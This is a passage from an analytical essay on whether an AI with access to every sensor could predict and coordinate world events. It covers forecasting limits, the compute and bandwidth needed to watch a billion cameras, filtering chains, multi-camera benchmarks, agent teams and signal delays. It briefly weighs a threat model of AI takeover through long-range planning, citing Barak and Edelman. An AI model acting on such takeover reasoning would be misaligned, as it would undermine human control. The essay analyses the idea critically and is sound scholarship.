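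Some things can be predicted far ahead despite chaos. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, and July will be warmer than January in Paris regardless of day-to-day weather. How much a sensor improves a forecast depends on what is being forecast and how far ahead.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Human lives are also hard to predict, though the reason is less clear. The largest direct test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Researchers had followed several thousand American children from birth, interviewing parents, testing the children and visiting homes. The organisers gave competing teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years up to age nine. They also gave the teams six outcomes at age 15 for half of the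 families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

160 teams submitted predictions, many of them using machine learning. The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 means perfect and 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model that used four variables did almost as well as the winners, so the other twelve thousand or so variables added very little.

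A defender of the access argument can point out that interviews every few years are far from constant observation, and that four thousand families may be too few to reveal complicated patterns. More recent research partly supports the second point. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens et al., 2024) describes a model trained on Danish national records of health, work, income and residence covering millions of people. The model predicted early deaths about 11 per cent better than earlier methods, which is a useful improvement but doesn't make individual deaths foreseeable.

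For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families from the original study. They argue that some of the prediction error comes from things the data left out or the algorithms failed to learn, and access to more data could reduce it. Some comes from events that happened after data collection ended. A child's grades at 15 can depend on an accident or a new friend at 13, which no sensor could have recorded when the child was nine. They expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

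### Forecasts that people react to

Unlike the weather, people can react to forecasts about them, and their reactions can make the forecasts wrong. If a navigation app tells every driver that a side road is clear, enough of them may take it to cause a jam, even though the cameras measured the traffic correctly.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it, provided that their behaviour changes smoothly with the forecast. The app would have to announce a travel time that stays correct after drivers respond to it. Its operator would need to know how drivers respond to announcements, and could learn this better by trying different announcements than by watching the road.

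Opponents are harder to predict than drivers because they want the forecast to fail. Fraudsters who work out which payments a bank's software flags will switch to payments it doesn't flag. An army that knows about the satellites overhead can hide its tanks or put out inflatable ones. Extra sensors help until the other side adapts, and then some of the new data may be planted to mislead.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take over it by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022) that AI has its greatest advantage in tasks with clear goals and quick feedback. Over longer periods, they argue, the real world is too chaotic for extra information and processing to improve predictions much. They conclude that an AI that plans decades ahead would have little advantage over people who set the long-term goals themselves and use AI for short-term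 tasks.

Barak and Edelman's point about prediction fits the evidence from weather and from the Fragile Families Challenge, but their conclusion about strategy doesn't fully follow. A chess program can't predict the exact position thirty moves ahead against a human player, yet it wins by finding slightly better moves each turn. Small short-term advantages can also accumulate outside chess. An investor who did 1 per cent better than a rival every week would be 68 per cent ahead after a year, without ever forecasting more than a week ahead. Their argument does count against the idea that an AI with every sensor could predict events decades ahead.

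### AI at the Metaculus Cup

Forecasting tournaments test how well people and AI systems predict politics, economics and other world events. On Metaculus, entrants estimate the probability of events, such as a country passing a certain law by a certain date, and the platform scores them once the outcomes are known. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters still predicted better than AI, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

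On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a separate set of questions. However, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with one of the AI forecasting companies, describes recent tournament results as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

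These systems had no special network of sensors. Most use large language models to read news and public documents. Their human rivals read these too, but far less in the same time. One system, from the company Preseen, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Telling the Future estimates that a model can do a week of its writer's research in half an hour.

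Sources disagree on how much the winners owe to better access to data. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* credits large amounts of public and private data, and the company Mantic gives its AI specialised, paywalled data. The Hindustan Times attributes much of the improvement to the language models themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. If that rough estimate is right, the private data and the extra software around the model together add about as much as half a year of ordinary progress in AI.

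A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Both groups could read the same news, so the additional 240 days came from skill.

The Cup's questions had answers by September, which limits how much its results count against Barak and Edelman. It shows that AI can beat nearly all human entrants over a few months, but it doesn't test forecasts over many years or advice about what to do. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Strategy depends on questions like these, and researchers are still preparing a better test.

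Forecasts of distant events have hardly any track record to judge. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a FutureSearch system spent five minutes researching cold viruses, vaccines and air cleaning, then gave a 7 per cent chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Its reasons sound sensible, including the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the lack of routine monitoring to measure a fall. Better monitoring would show how many people have a cold today, but not whether someone will invent a good vaccine in 2035.

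## The computing power needed to process every feed

More sensor data helps an AI only if it can process the data. Cameras are the main test of whether it has enough computing power, because one camera produces more data than thousands of meters or thermometers. Suppose an AI looks at one picture a second from each of the world's roughly one billion surveillance cameras.

### Tokens

According to Google's developer guide *Media resolution*, its current Gemini models use 70 tokens for each frame of video by default, which is enough to recognise most actions. Reading small text requires a higher setting that uses 280 tokens a frame. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives the default rate as one frame a second, and still lists an older figure of 258 tokens for a small picture.

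At low detail, the cameras would produce

$$10^9 \text{ cameras} \times 1 \text{ frame a second} \times 70 \text{ tokens} = 7 \times 10^{10} \text{ tokens a second}$$

That is about 181 quadrillion (million billion) tokens a month. High detail would raise the total to 726 quadrillion, and the older figure of 258 tokens would give about 670 quadrillion.

Twenty billion simple sensors, each sending ten tokens a minute, would add only about 5 per cent to the low-detail total. But 340 million connected cars with four cameras each would more than double that total.

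No company processes nearly this much today. Google processes over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, according to Pichai's *I/O 2026* (2026). ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, passed 180 trillion tokens a day with its Doubao models in June, or about 5.4 quadrillion a month, according to Yicai's *火山引擎总裁谭待：豆包大模型日均Tokens使用量已突破180万亿* (2026). China as a whole used over 500 trillion a day that month, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Watching every camera at low detail would take about 57 times Google's volume, or 12 times China's.

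These comparisons are rough, because a token takes much more computing power to process on a large model than on a small one. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* also points out that token counts measure computing effort more than useful work, though computing effort is the relevant quantity here.

The gap could also close quickly. Google's monthly total grew about sevenfold in the year to May 2026. The part that outside developers use grew more than fourfold in the year to October, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). If Google could get enough chips, it would go from the May total to 181 quadrillion a month in about two years at the sevenfold rate, or about three at the fourfold rate.

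### Chips and electricity

To process a token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with each weight it uses. Many models use only a fraction of their weights, called the active parameters, on any one token. A fairly small model with 10 billion active parameters therefore needs about $2 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token.

The usual yardstick for AI chips is Nvidia's H100. Its performance rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* works out at about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a more realistic rate is 40 per cent of that, or $4 \times 10^{14}$. At low detail, the small model would need

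$$\frac{7 \times 10^{10} \times 2 \times 10^{10}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 3.5 \text{ million chips}$$

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's computing at 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

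| Tokens a frame | Active parameters | Chips needed | Share of chips running at end of 2025 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 billion | 3.5 million | 22% | 4 GW |
| 280 | 10 billion | 14 million | 88% | 16 GW |
| 70 | 100 billion | 35 million | 219% | 39 GW |
| 280 | 100 billion | 140 million | 875% | 156 GW |

Four gigawatts is a little less than New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

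The table leaves out some work, such as turning pictures into tokens, relating each picture to earlier ones and writing any output. But many operators run models with 8-bit numbers, which can roughly halve the number of chips needed. Processing video at 30 frames a second would multiply every figure by 30.

Google owns more AI chips than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of about four million H100s running at the end of 2025. Those chips could barely have processed every camera's feed at low detail with the small model, and only if Google had shut down its own AI products and its customers'. Governments would find it harder to assemble the chips, because five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

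The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the running stock triples again in both 2026 and 2027, it will reach 144 million H100-equivalents, and the most demanding row of the table would use about all of it. Epoch AI warns that this pace may not last. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year, and sustaining the growth would eventually require AI to speed up the whole economy.

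### Moving the video

The video also has to reach the chips. A compressed stream takes about 2 megabits a second, so a billion cameras would send 2 petabits (two million billion bits) a second. *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026) puts the capacity of all internet links between countries at 2.26 petabits a second, so the cameras would use 89 per cent of it.

That figure excludes the private international networks of Google, Amazon and other large companies. TeleGeography's *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* (2025) includes them and gives a total almost three times as large.

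Most of the video would not need to cross a border, since data centres in each country could process it. But it would still roughly double the load on national networks. The world's fixed lines carried about 7,300 exabytes in 2025, according to United Nations figures in Awesome Capital's *Global Internet Traffic Has Doubled Since 2020* (2026). That is an average of 1.9 petabits a second.

Sending all the data to a single site would be much harder. DE-CIX is one of the largest operators of internet exchanges, where networks hand data to each other. The traffic reported in its *Global data traffic volume hits record-breaking 79 exabytes at Internet Exchanges* (2026) averages 20 terabits a second across all its exchanges, a hundredth of what the cameras would send. An AI that watched every camera would therefore have to run in many places, close to the cameras, and send only its findings from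 one place to another.

Sending only the pictures that the AI looks at would reduce network traffic. One compressed 50-kilobyte picture every second takes 0.4 megabits per second, a fifth of the full stream. The bottleneck would then be the chips and their cost rather than the network.

### The bill

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, costs $0.30 per million input tokens, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%*. At that price, watching a billion cameras at low detail would cost about $660 a year per camera, or $660 billion in total, which is comparable with the world's spending on AI chips and data centres. Few people would pay $660 a year to watch a garden shed, though a factory might pay it to watch an expensive machine.

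Processing every feed could become much cheaper. Epoch AI says that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. If that continued, the bill would fall to a tenth in about nine years. Smaller models could cut it sooner. If a model with one billion active parameters could do the same job as one with ten billion, the computing cost would fall by roughly 90 per cent on the same chips.

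Prices can also rise when demand grows faster than supply. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in 2026. According to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026), a Chinese government institute found that the average price of Chinese model services had nearly doubled since late 2025. Part of that increase may reflect newer and better models, so it doesn't show that the same ability became more expensive. Still, the price of processing every camera feed may not fall every year.

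### Watching most feeds cheaply

Few of these pictures need detailed analysis. A camera in an empty car park sends nearly the same picture all night, so a sensible system would use only a little computing power on most feeds and save the bulk of it for the rest. Google's earthquake system already works like this, with each phone sending nothing until it detects shaking.

Engineers can arrange cameras and models in a chain:

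1. A chip in the camera compares each picture with the one before and sends it on only if something has moved.
2. A small model in a nearby data centre looks at those pictures and discards the routine ones.
3. A large model examines what is left, in high detail.

Suppose each camera sends 5 per cent of its pictures to a small model with one billion active parameters, which passes 1 per cent of those to a large model with 100 billion. The small model then processes 50 million pictures a second across the world, which takes about 17,500 chips at 70 tokens a picture. The large model processes 500,000 pictures a second at 280 tokens each, which takes 70,000 chips. Processing every picture with the large model would take 140 million chips. The two models together need 87,500, which is about half a per cent of the computing power in use at the end of 2025 and well within the reach of a large company.

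Another approach is to store the video and analyze it only when someone has a question. Ring's search for lost dogs works this way. A camera recording at 2 megabits a second can keep about six days of video on a 128-gigabyte memory card.

*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes how Google made such searches cheaper. The model selects which moments of a video to load, and whether to use the pictures, the sound or the transcript, instead of reading the whole video at a fixed rate. By Google's own measurements, this cuts token use by up to 88 per cent and cost by up to 66 per cent, with slightly better accuracy. PPC Land reports that in one test on long videos, the average question took 47,700 tokens instead of 397,600. Part of the accuracy gain comes from looking more closely at the right moment, since split-second events are easy to miss at one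 frame a second.

These savings depend on having something specific to look for. A model searching for a yellow raincoat can skip the hours when the platform was empty. A live system meant to detect anything important has no such basis for skipping data, so it has to check everything at least briefly.

### What the filters miss

A motion trigger does not respond to anything that stays still. It would send thousands of pictures of commuters and none of a man who has been lying unconscious on a bench for an hour. It would also miss a machine that has stopped when it should be running. Programmers can add a rule for each such case, but only after somebody has thought of it.

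The small model is most likely to fail on unfamiliar events. It can learn to flag fires and fights from thousands of examples, but it has far fewer examples of a new kind of fraud or an unusual crack in a bridge. The large model's better reasoning would be most useful for these unfamiliar events, but the large model doesn't receive the data that the small one discards.

Errors also accumulate along the chain. If the motion trigger catches 95 per cent of important events and the small model catches 90 per cent of those, about 14 per cent of important events never reach the large model. The operator can estimate this loss by sending the large model a random sample of all the pictures. Sampling one picture in 10,000 would take another 14,000 chips. The sample would reveal common mistakes but would almost certainly miss an event that occurs on only three cameras worldwide.

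Filtering video on the camera reduces transmission the most. A billion cameras that each sent a 200-byte message once a minute would need about 27 gigabits a second, which is 75,000 times less than full video. But if the camera deletes the pictures, nobody can check them later for anything else. If a camera reported only the number of people in a shop, the police couldn't use it a week later to look for a red van outside.

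The most serious loss for the access argument is information that matters only when feeds are combined. A van passing one school is not worth reporting, but the same van passing forty schools in a week might be. A filter that judges each camera separately would discard all forty sightings. The cameras could keep them by recording every number plate, which would take little data because a plate is only a few characters long, but somebody would first have to realise that plates were worth recording.

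### Ten bits a second

People are even more selective. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human senses take in about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour expresses only about ten. In one of their examples, a fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes ten bits a second. They found similar rates in other tasks, including playing Tetris.

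Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate of ten bits per second leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. A waiter carrying a full tray through a crowd constantly corrects his balance and grip, although he may make only one conscious decision on the way. That figure is therefore a better estimate of how fast people make deliberate choices than of everything the brain does.

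The two figures also measure different things. The billion bits are mostly the raw capacity of the cells in the eye, and neighbouring cells respond to much the same light. A high-definition camera has similar repetition in its output, which is about 1.5 gigabits a second before compression and perhaps 2 megabits afterwards. So part of the gap between the senses and behaviour is repetition that the brain can remove without losing much, and only the rest is selection. Even if the figure for the senses were a thousand times too high and the figure for behaviour a thousand times too low, people would still take in a hundred times more information than they act on.

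People also miss things when they focus on part of what they see. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a film failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

An AI could watch far more than a person can. A guard can study one picture at a time, while the large model in the chain would study 500,000 a second. Computing power therefore doesn't rule out an AI that receives every camera feed, but for now it limits how closely the AI can examine each one. The quality of the results depends on which 500,000 pictures it studies each second. If the selection is poor, they will mostly show swaying branches and passing cats, and buying more chips would only add more pictures like these.

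## Combining many streams into one system

Even if the filters work well and the AI studies the right 500,000 pictures each second, it still has to combine them. Say a lorry hits a cyclist and drives off, and six cameras record parts of its route. To find the lorry, the AI has to turn the six recordings into one account of where it went.

### Following a lorry through six cameras

The AI first has to put the recordings on the same clock and the same map. If a pharmacy's camera runs 40 seconds slow, the AI will place a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour more than half a kilometre ahead of its real position. It might conclude that the lorry passed the pharmacy before the collision. The AI also needs each camera's location and direction, which the owner may never have written down.

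Next, the system has to recognise the same lorry from different angles and in different light. If a thousand cameras each show 20 vehicles, there are 20,000 sightings and about 200 million pairs that could be the same vehicle. A program that wrongly matched one pair in 100,000 would produce about 2,000 false matches. Most pairs are easy to rule out because a lorry can't be in two suburbs in the same second, but this check only works if the cameras' clocks are right.

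Then there are contradictions to settle. Suppose two sources put the lorry 100 metres apart, one with a typical error $\sigma_1$ of 10 metres and the other with a typical error $\sigma_2$ of 50. If their errors are unrelated, the standard method weights each position by the inverse of its squared error:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

The better source gets 25 times the weight, so the combined position $\hat{x}$ is about 4 metres from that source's reading. This is sensible if both sources detected the same lorry. If they detected different lorries, the formula still gives a position, but there may be no lorry there.

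The AI also has to keep a lasting record of sightings and its reasons for linking them. If the police find a lorry with a dented bumper a week later, the AI can then undo any link that turns out to be wrong.

Finally, the system has to select the information in the six recordings that matters for the decision at hand. An officer sending out a patrol car needs the lorry's latest position and the roads it could have reached since, while a court needs the lorry's speed at the junction.

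Combining data is easier in Google's earthquake system because the phones all report the same kind of event, with a time and a place, and the server doesn't have to determine whether two of them detected the same object, such as a lorry.

### Fourteen seconds of a thousand cameras

A language model can combine only what is in its context window. Gemini 3.7 Flash has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*. The table shows how much video fits into a million tokens at one frame a second, using Google's low-detail, older and high-detail rates.

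| Tokens a frame | One camera | A thousand cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4 hours | 14 seconds |
| 258 | 65 minutes | 3.9 seconds |
| 280 | 60 minutes | 3.6 seconds |

A single low-detail frame from each of the world's billion cameras would fill the model's context window 70,000 times. A window ten times as large would hold less than two and a half minutes of footage from a thousand cameras.

Models can also become less accurate as the window fills up. In one common test, MRCR, the model must reproduce a particular one of eight very similar items hidden in a long text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports an average score of 97.0 per cent for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, an eighth of the window. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported 77.0 per cent at that length and 26.3 per cent at a million tokens. Newer models may lose much less accuracy on longer texts,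 but a high score at 128,000 tokens doesn't establish that.

AI models no longer have great difficulty with long videos from a single camera. Google DeepMind reports a score of 85.4 per cent on LVBench, which tests how well models answer questions about long videos. Videos from several cameras are harder.

### Tests with several cameras

Most models were developed to process one video at a time. Given several, they typically join the frames into a single sequence, according to *A Skill-augmented Agentic Framework and Benchmark for Multi-Video Understanding* (2026). If six cameras record the same minute, the model receives the footage as one six-minute video and has to infer which frames show the same moment.

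*SYNCR* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps of integration almost one by one, using simulated videos for which the correct answers are known exactly. In one task, the model sees three clips of the same event from different angles and must work out how far apart in time they begin. In others, it must find an object from one video in another, count the objects in three overlapping videos without counting any twice, or plan a route through rooms that each video shows only in part.

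The best of the models tested, which included GPT-6 Astra, answered 64.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Four graduate students, whose answers the researchers combined by majority vote, got 89.5 per cent on a sample of the questions. One student alone would probably have scored lower, which would narrow the human lead. The models did relatively well at putting clips in order and worst at saying which object in two videos moved fastest, where the best score was 29.8 per cent. Larger models and extra training in reasoning helped with timing but did not reliably help with tracking objects or piecing together a whole scene.

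Lack of space in the context window can't explain these results. With every frame included, at 70 tokens a frame, three of the 20-second videos would take about 21,000 tokens, or 2 per cent of a million-token window.

*CrossView* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 6,000 questions about footage from two to eight cameras at once, mostly from cars and security networks. It reports consistently low accuracy, even for GPT-5.2, the strongest kind of model tested, though OpenAI has released several stronger models since. A program generated the questions from labels on the footage, GPT-5.2 worded them, and no person checked them, so flawed questions may explain some of the wrong answers.

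Engineers can use other software for some of this work instead of a language model. Shah and colleagues point out that driving software already merges images from a car's cameras into one view from above, and that other programs track vehicles from camera to camera across a city. These programs output positions and identities, which a language model could then reason about. Scores on the harder tests may also rise quickly, because simulators like the ones used for *SYNCR* can produce as many training examples as needed.

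### Summaries, databases and sub-agents

There are three usual ways to work with more material than fits in a context window, and each of them loses something.

One way to combine the streams is to summarise them. An hour of video from one camera takes 252,000 tokens at low detail, while a written summary might take 200. A million-token window holds 5,000 such summaries. If a model condensed every 5,000 summaries into one and repeated this with the results, three layers would be enough for a billion cameras. But the top layer would have only a thousandth of a token for each camera. A summary of an ordinary morning on a street would leave out a white lorry, and that detail would be missing if a collision later made it important.

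A database keeps much more. It can store every sighting with its time, place and number plate, and find one among billions very quickly. It can't answer questions about details nobody chose to record, such as a dented bumper. If the camera has kept the video, the AI can go back and look, as in the selective method that Doshi and Lučić describe. PPC Land reports that this method answers questions about hour-long videos with roughly 90 per cent accuracy, at close to $0.10 a question. At that price, one question about a day of video from a thousand cameras would cost about $2,400. PPC Land also notes that Google's largest saving in tokens and its largest gain in accuracy come from different tests.

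The third way is to divide the work among sub-agents. Each one is a model with its own context window. It watches a few feeds or specialises in one task, and reports to a coordinator. The coordinator receives only these reports, so if the agent watching the pharmacy doesn't mention that the clock looks wrong, the coordinator has no reason to suspect a problem.

### When a team does worse than one agent

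*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) measured what agents gain and lose by working in a team. It compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of task, model and organisation. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, every agent could talk to every other, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct talk between agents. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total computing budget.

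| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The sixth set, work on a computer's command line, gave mixed results. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news, but in the Minecraft tasks each step depends on the one before. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third had anything useful to do, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

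Mistakes also spread through teams. Kim and colleagues used a measure based on the extra work that failed coordination causes, and found that errors grew 17.2-fold when the agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked them. But the teams' task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

Finding the lorry partly resembles both extremes in the table. A thousand agents can search a thousand feeds at once, much as they would divide up financial documents. Following the lorry from one camera to the next is more like the Minecraft tasks, because where to look next depends on where it was last seen.

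The equal budgets make this a fair test of coordination, but the test leaves out the main reason to use a team for sensors, which is that no single agent can read a thousand feeds. In these tasks, one agent could read everything it needed. The models were also no better than the best of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better models could write better reports to each other, but they could also make teams less useful, since extra agents tended to hurt performance where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time.

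Adding more agents also adds coordination work. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built software applications, and teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. In larger teams, the extra tokens used for coordination outweighed the savings. The experiment measured token use, not the quality of the applications, so eight isn't necessarily the best team size.

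### A tenth of a second

Distance sets another limit. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes about 100 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth, and a round trip takes about 200. Actual delays are longer because cables don't follow the shortest route.

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) worked out what such delays mean for very large minds. He compared the time a signal needs to cross a system with the time the system needs for one step of processing:

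$$S = \frac{\text{length}}{\text{speed} \times \text{time per step}}$$

For the human brain, he assumed a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres a second and a step of a thousandth of a second. That makes $S$ about 1, so a signal crosses the brain in roughly one step. For chips that take a billion steps a second, linked by fibre over half the planet, $S$ is 100 million. Fetching data from the far side would take 200 million steps, because the request and the reply each have to make the trip.

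A system that keeps all its parts synchronised therefore has to slow down as it grows. The human mind takes roughly a tenth of a second to act as a whole, and Sandberg calculated that a mind of that speed could be at most 30,000 kilometres across, even if its signals travelled at the speed of light. In fibre the limit is 20,000 kilometres, so it would only just fit on the Earth. His later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a planet-sized system about 25 steps a second. Such a system could keep up with a conversation, but its chips would be idle almost all the time.

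Wiring is also a problem because it takes up space. Sandberg sketched a computer somewhat larger than the Earth in which each part has about 100 links, only one of them long-distance. The long links alone would fill nearly the whole interior, and the computing parts would form a layer little more than a kilometre thick on the surface.

The alternative is loose coupling, in which each region runs at its own speed and exchanges occasional messages with the others. Sandberg points out that the brain already does something similar, with fast, low-level systems handling most perception and movement and slower ones stepping in when needed. He conjectures that much larger minds could add more such levels without losing their unity.

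For most uses of sensors, loose coupling is probably enough. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost three metres in 200 milliseconds, so its onboard computer has to control the braking without waiting for data from distant sensors. Tracking an epidemic requires data from around the world, but a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter. Copies of a model can also pool what they have learned by merging their weights, which doesn't require them to run in step.

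Loose coupling means the parts can make conflicting decisions. Two regional parts of the AI might assign the same spare ventilator to different hospitals in the same tenth of a second. The usual remedy is to put one part in charge of the ventilator and have the others send it requests, which brings back some of the delay. Large companies and armies handle this problem in much the same way, so a planet-sized AI might be organised more like one of them than like a single brain.

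### Maven

The US military's Maven Smart System puts detections from satellites, drones and other sources on a shared map, where soldiers check possible targets and pass them on for a decision. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects in drone video automatically.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. With it, about 20 people could reportedly do targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This claimed hundredfold gain in efficiency comes from comparing recent exercises with a war two decades earlier. Weapons and communications also changed in that time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the software.

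Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that the corps's human analysts correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose figure fell below 30 per cent in snow. The software may have improved since, but in 2024 its benefit must have come largely from bringing information together and saving people time, while people still settled many of the contradictions.

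### Does connection alone make a mind?

Engineers and soldiers spent years making Maven work, but in the awakening version of the access argument, integration would happen by itself once enough things were connected.

Schneider gives the most careful account of how such a combined system could arise. Her account is based on weak emergence, which also occurs in a stock market crash. She adds "dissolvence", the loss of freedom when parts join a whole. Cells in an animal can no longer live independently, but the animal processes information more efficiently than separate cells could. She suggests that a global brain might develop through cycles of emergence and dissolvence.

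Combining systems does not always produce an intelligent one. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set prices based on each other's prices. One charged about 1.27 times the other's price, and the other charged slightly less than the first, so every round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. The price of a biology book rose to over $23 million. Neither seller had planned this, and both would have done better with a fixed price.

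The comparison with cells also has a gap. Cells in an animal work together because evolution eliminated animals whose cells did so badly, over hundreds of millions of years. Competition between companies might select for useful connections in a similar way, but mostly through people who design products. Schneider's main example of close integration is Google's services, such as mail, maps and search, which share data and respond to each other in real time. She says that centralised goals and decisions guide their development, so they are an example of deliberate design.

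Language models gained some abilities unexpectedly as they grew, which a defender could cite as support. Schneider mentions these abilities too, though she allows that some may only have gone unmeasured in smaller models. But training had adjusted every weight in the language models to reduce a measured error, whereas nothing similar adjusts the links between the world's cameras and thermostats unless somebody sets it up.

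The experiments by Kim and colleagues are also relevant because the agents they connected were already capable. When every agent could talk to every other, the team did 74.5 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis but 41.5 per cent worse at planning in Minecraft. These teams were small, and a network of billions might behave differently, but the results do not suggest that connection by itself reliably improves problem solving.

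Schneider thinks a global brain with hidden capacities may already exist. Investigators could look for such capacities by finding a problem that the network solves even though nobody designed any of its services, or any combination of them, to solve it. If the network lost this ability when investigators cut the links between the services, connection would have produced it. This would be the first real evidence that the network had advanced beyond the worm Pentland compared it to in 2015.

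## Learning shared across copies, cars and robots

Connected copies of the same model can share what each has learned by exchanging changes to their weights. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks this exchange makes digital systems "a better form of intelligence than us". If he is right, connecting a fleet of cars or robots could make their shared model more capable, as well as better informed about where things are.

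### Hinton's argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton starts from a difference in hardware. Engineers can copy a model's weights from one digital computer to another and run the same model there. What a person has learned depends on the connections in their particular brain, so it dies with them unless they have taught it to someone. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

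Copies of a model don't need to teach each other in this way. Thousands of them can each study different data, work out how they would change their weights, and then all apply the average of those changes. This keeps them identical, so they can do it again. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In another talk, *Can the brain do weight-sharing?*, he called this sharing the main feature that makes digital intelligence superior.

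In a podcast interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, he said that copies with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned, while a spoken sentence carries perhaps a hundred, which makes the copies billions of times better at sharing. He expects the advantage to grow as AI agents start to act in the real world. Software can process stored pictures much faster than a brain could, but it can't make a traffic light change sooner, so a company needs more cars to get more driving experience in a day.

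The rule for updating the weights is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

$w$ stands for the weights and $N$ for the number of copies. The gradient $g_i$ measures how much copy $i$'s error would rise if each weight increased slightly. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that limits the size of each step. If three copies calculate gradients of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 for the same weight, the average is 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.02 in all three copies, although the second copy's gradient alone would have raised it slightly. Hinton, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, says the copies change their weights "by the average of what everybody wants".

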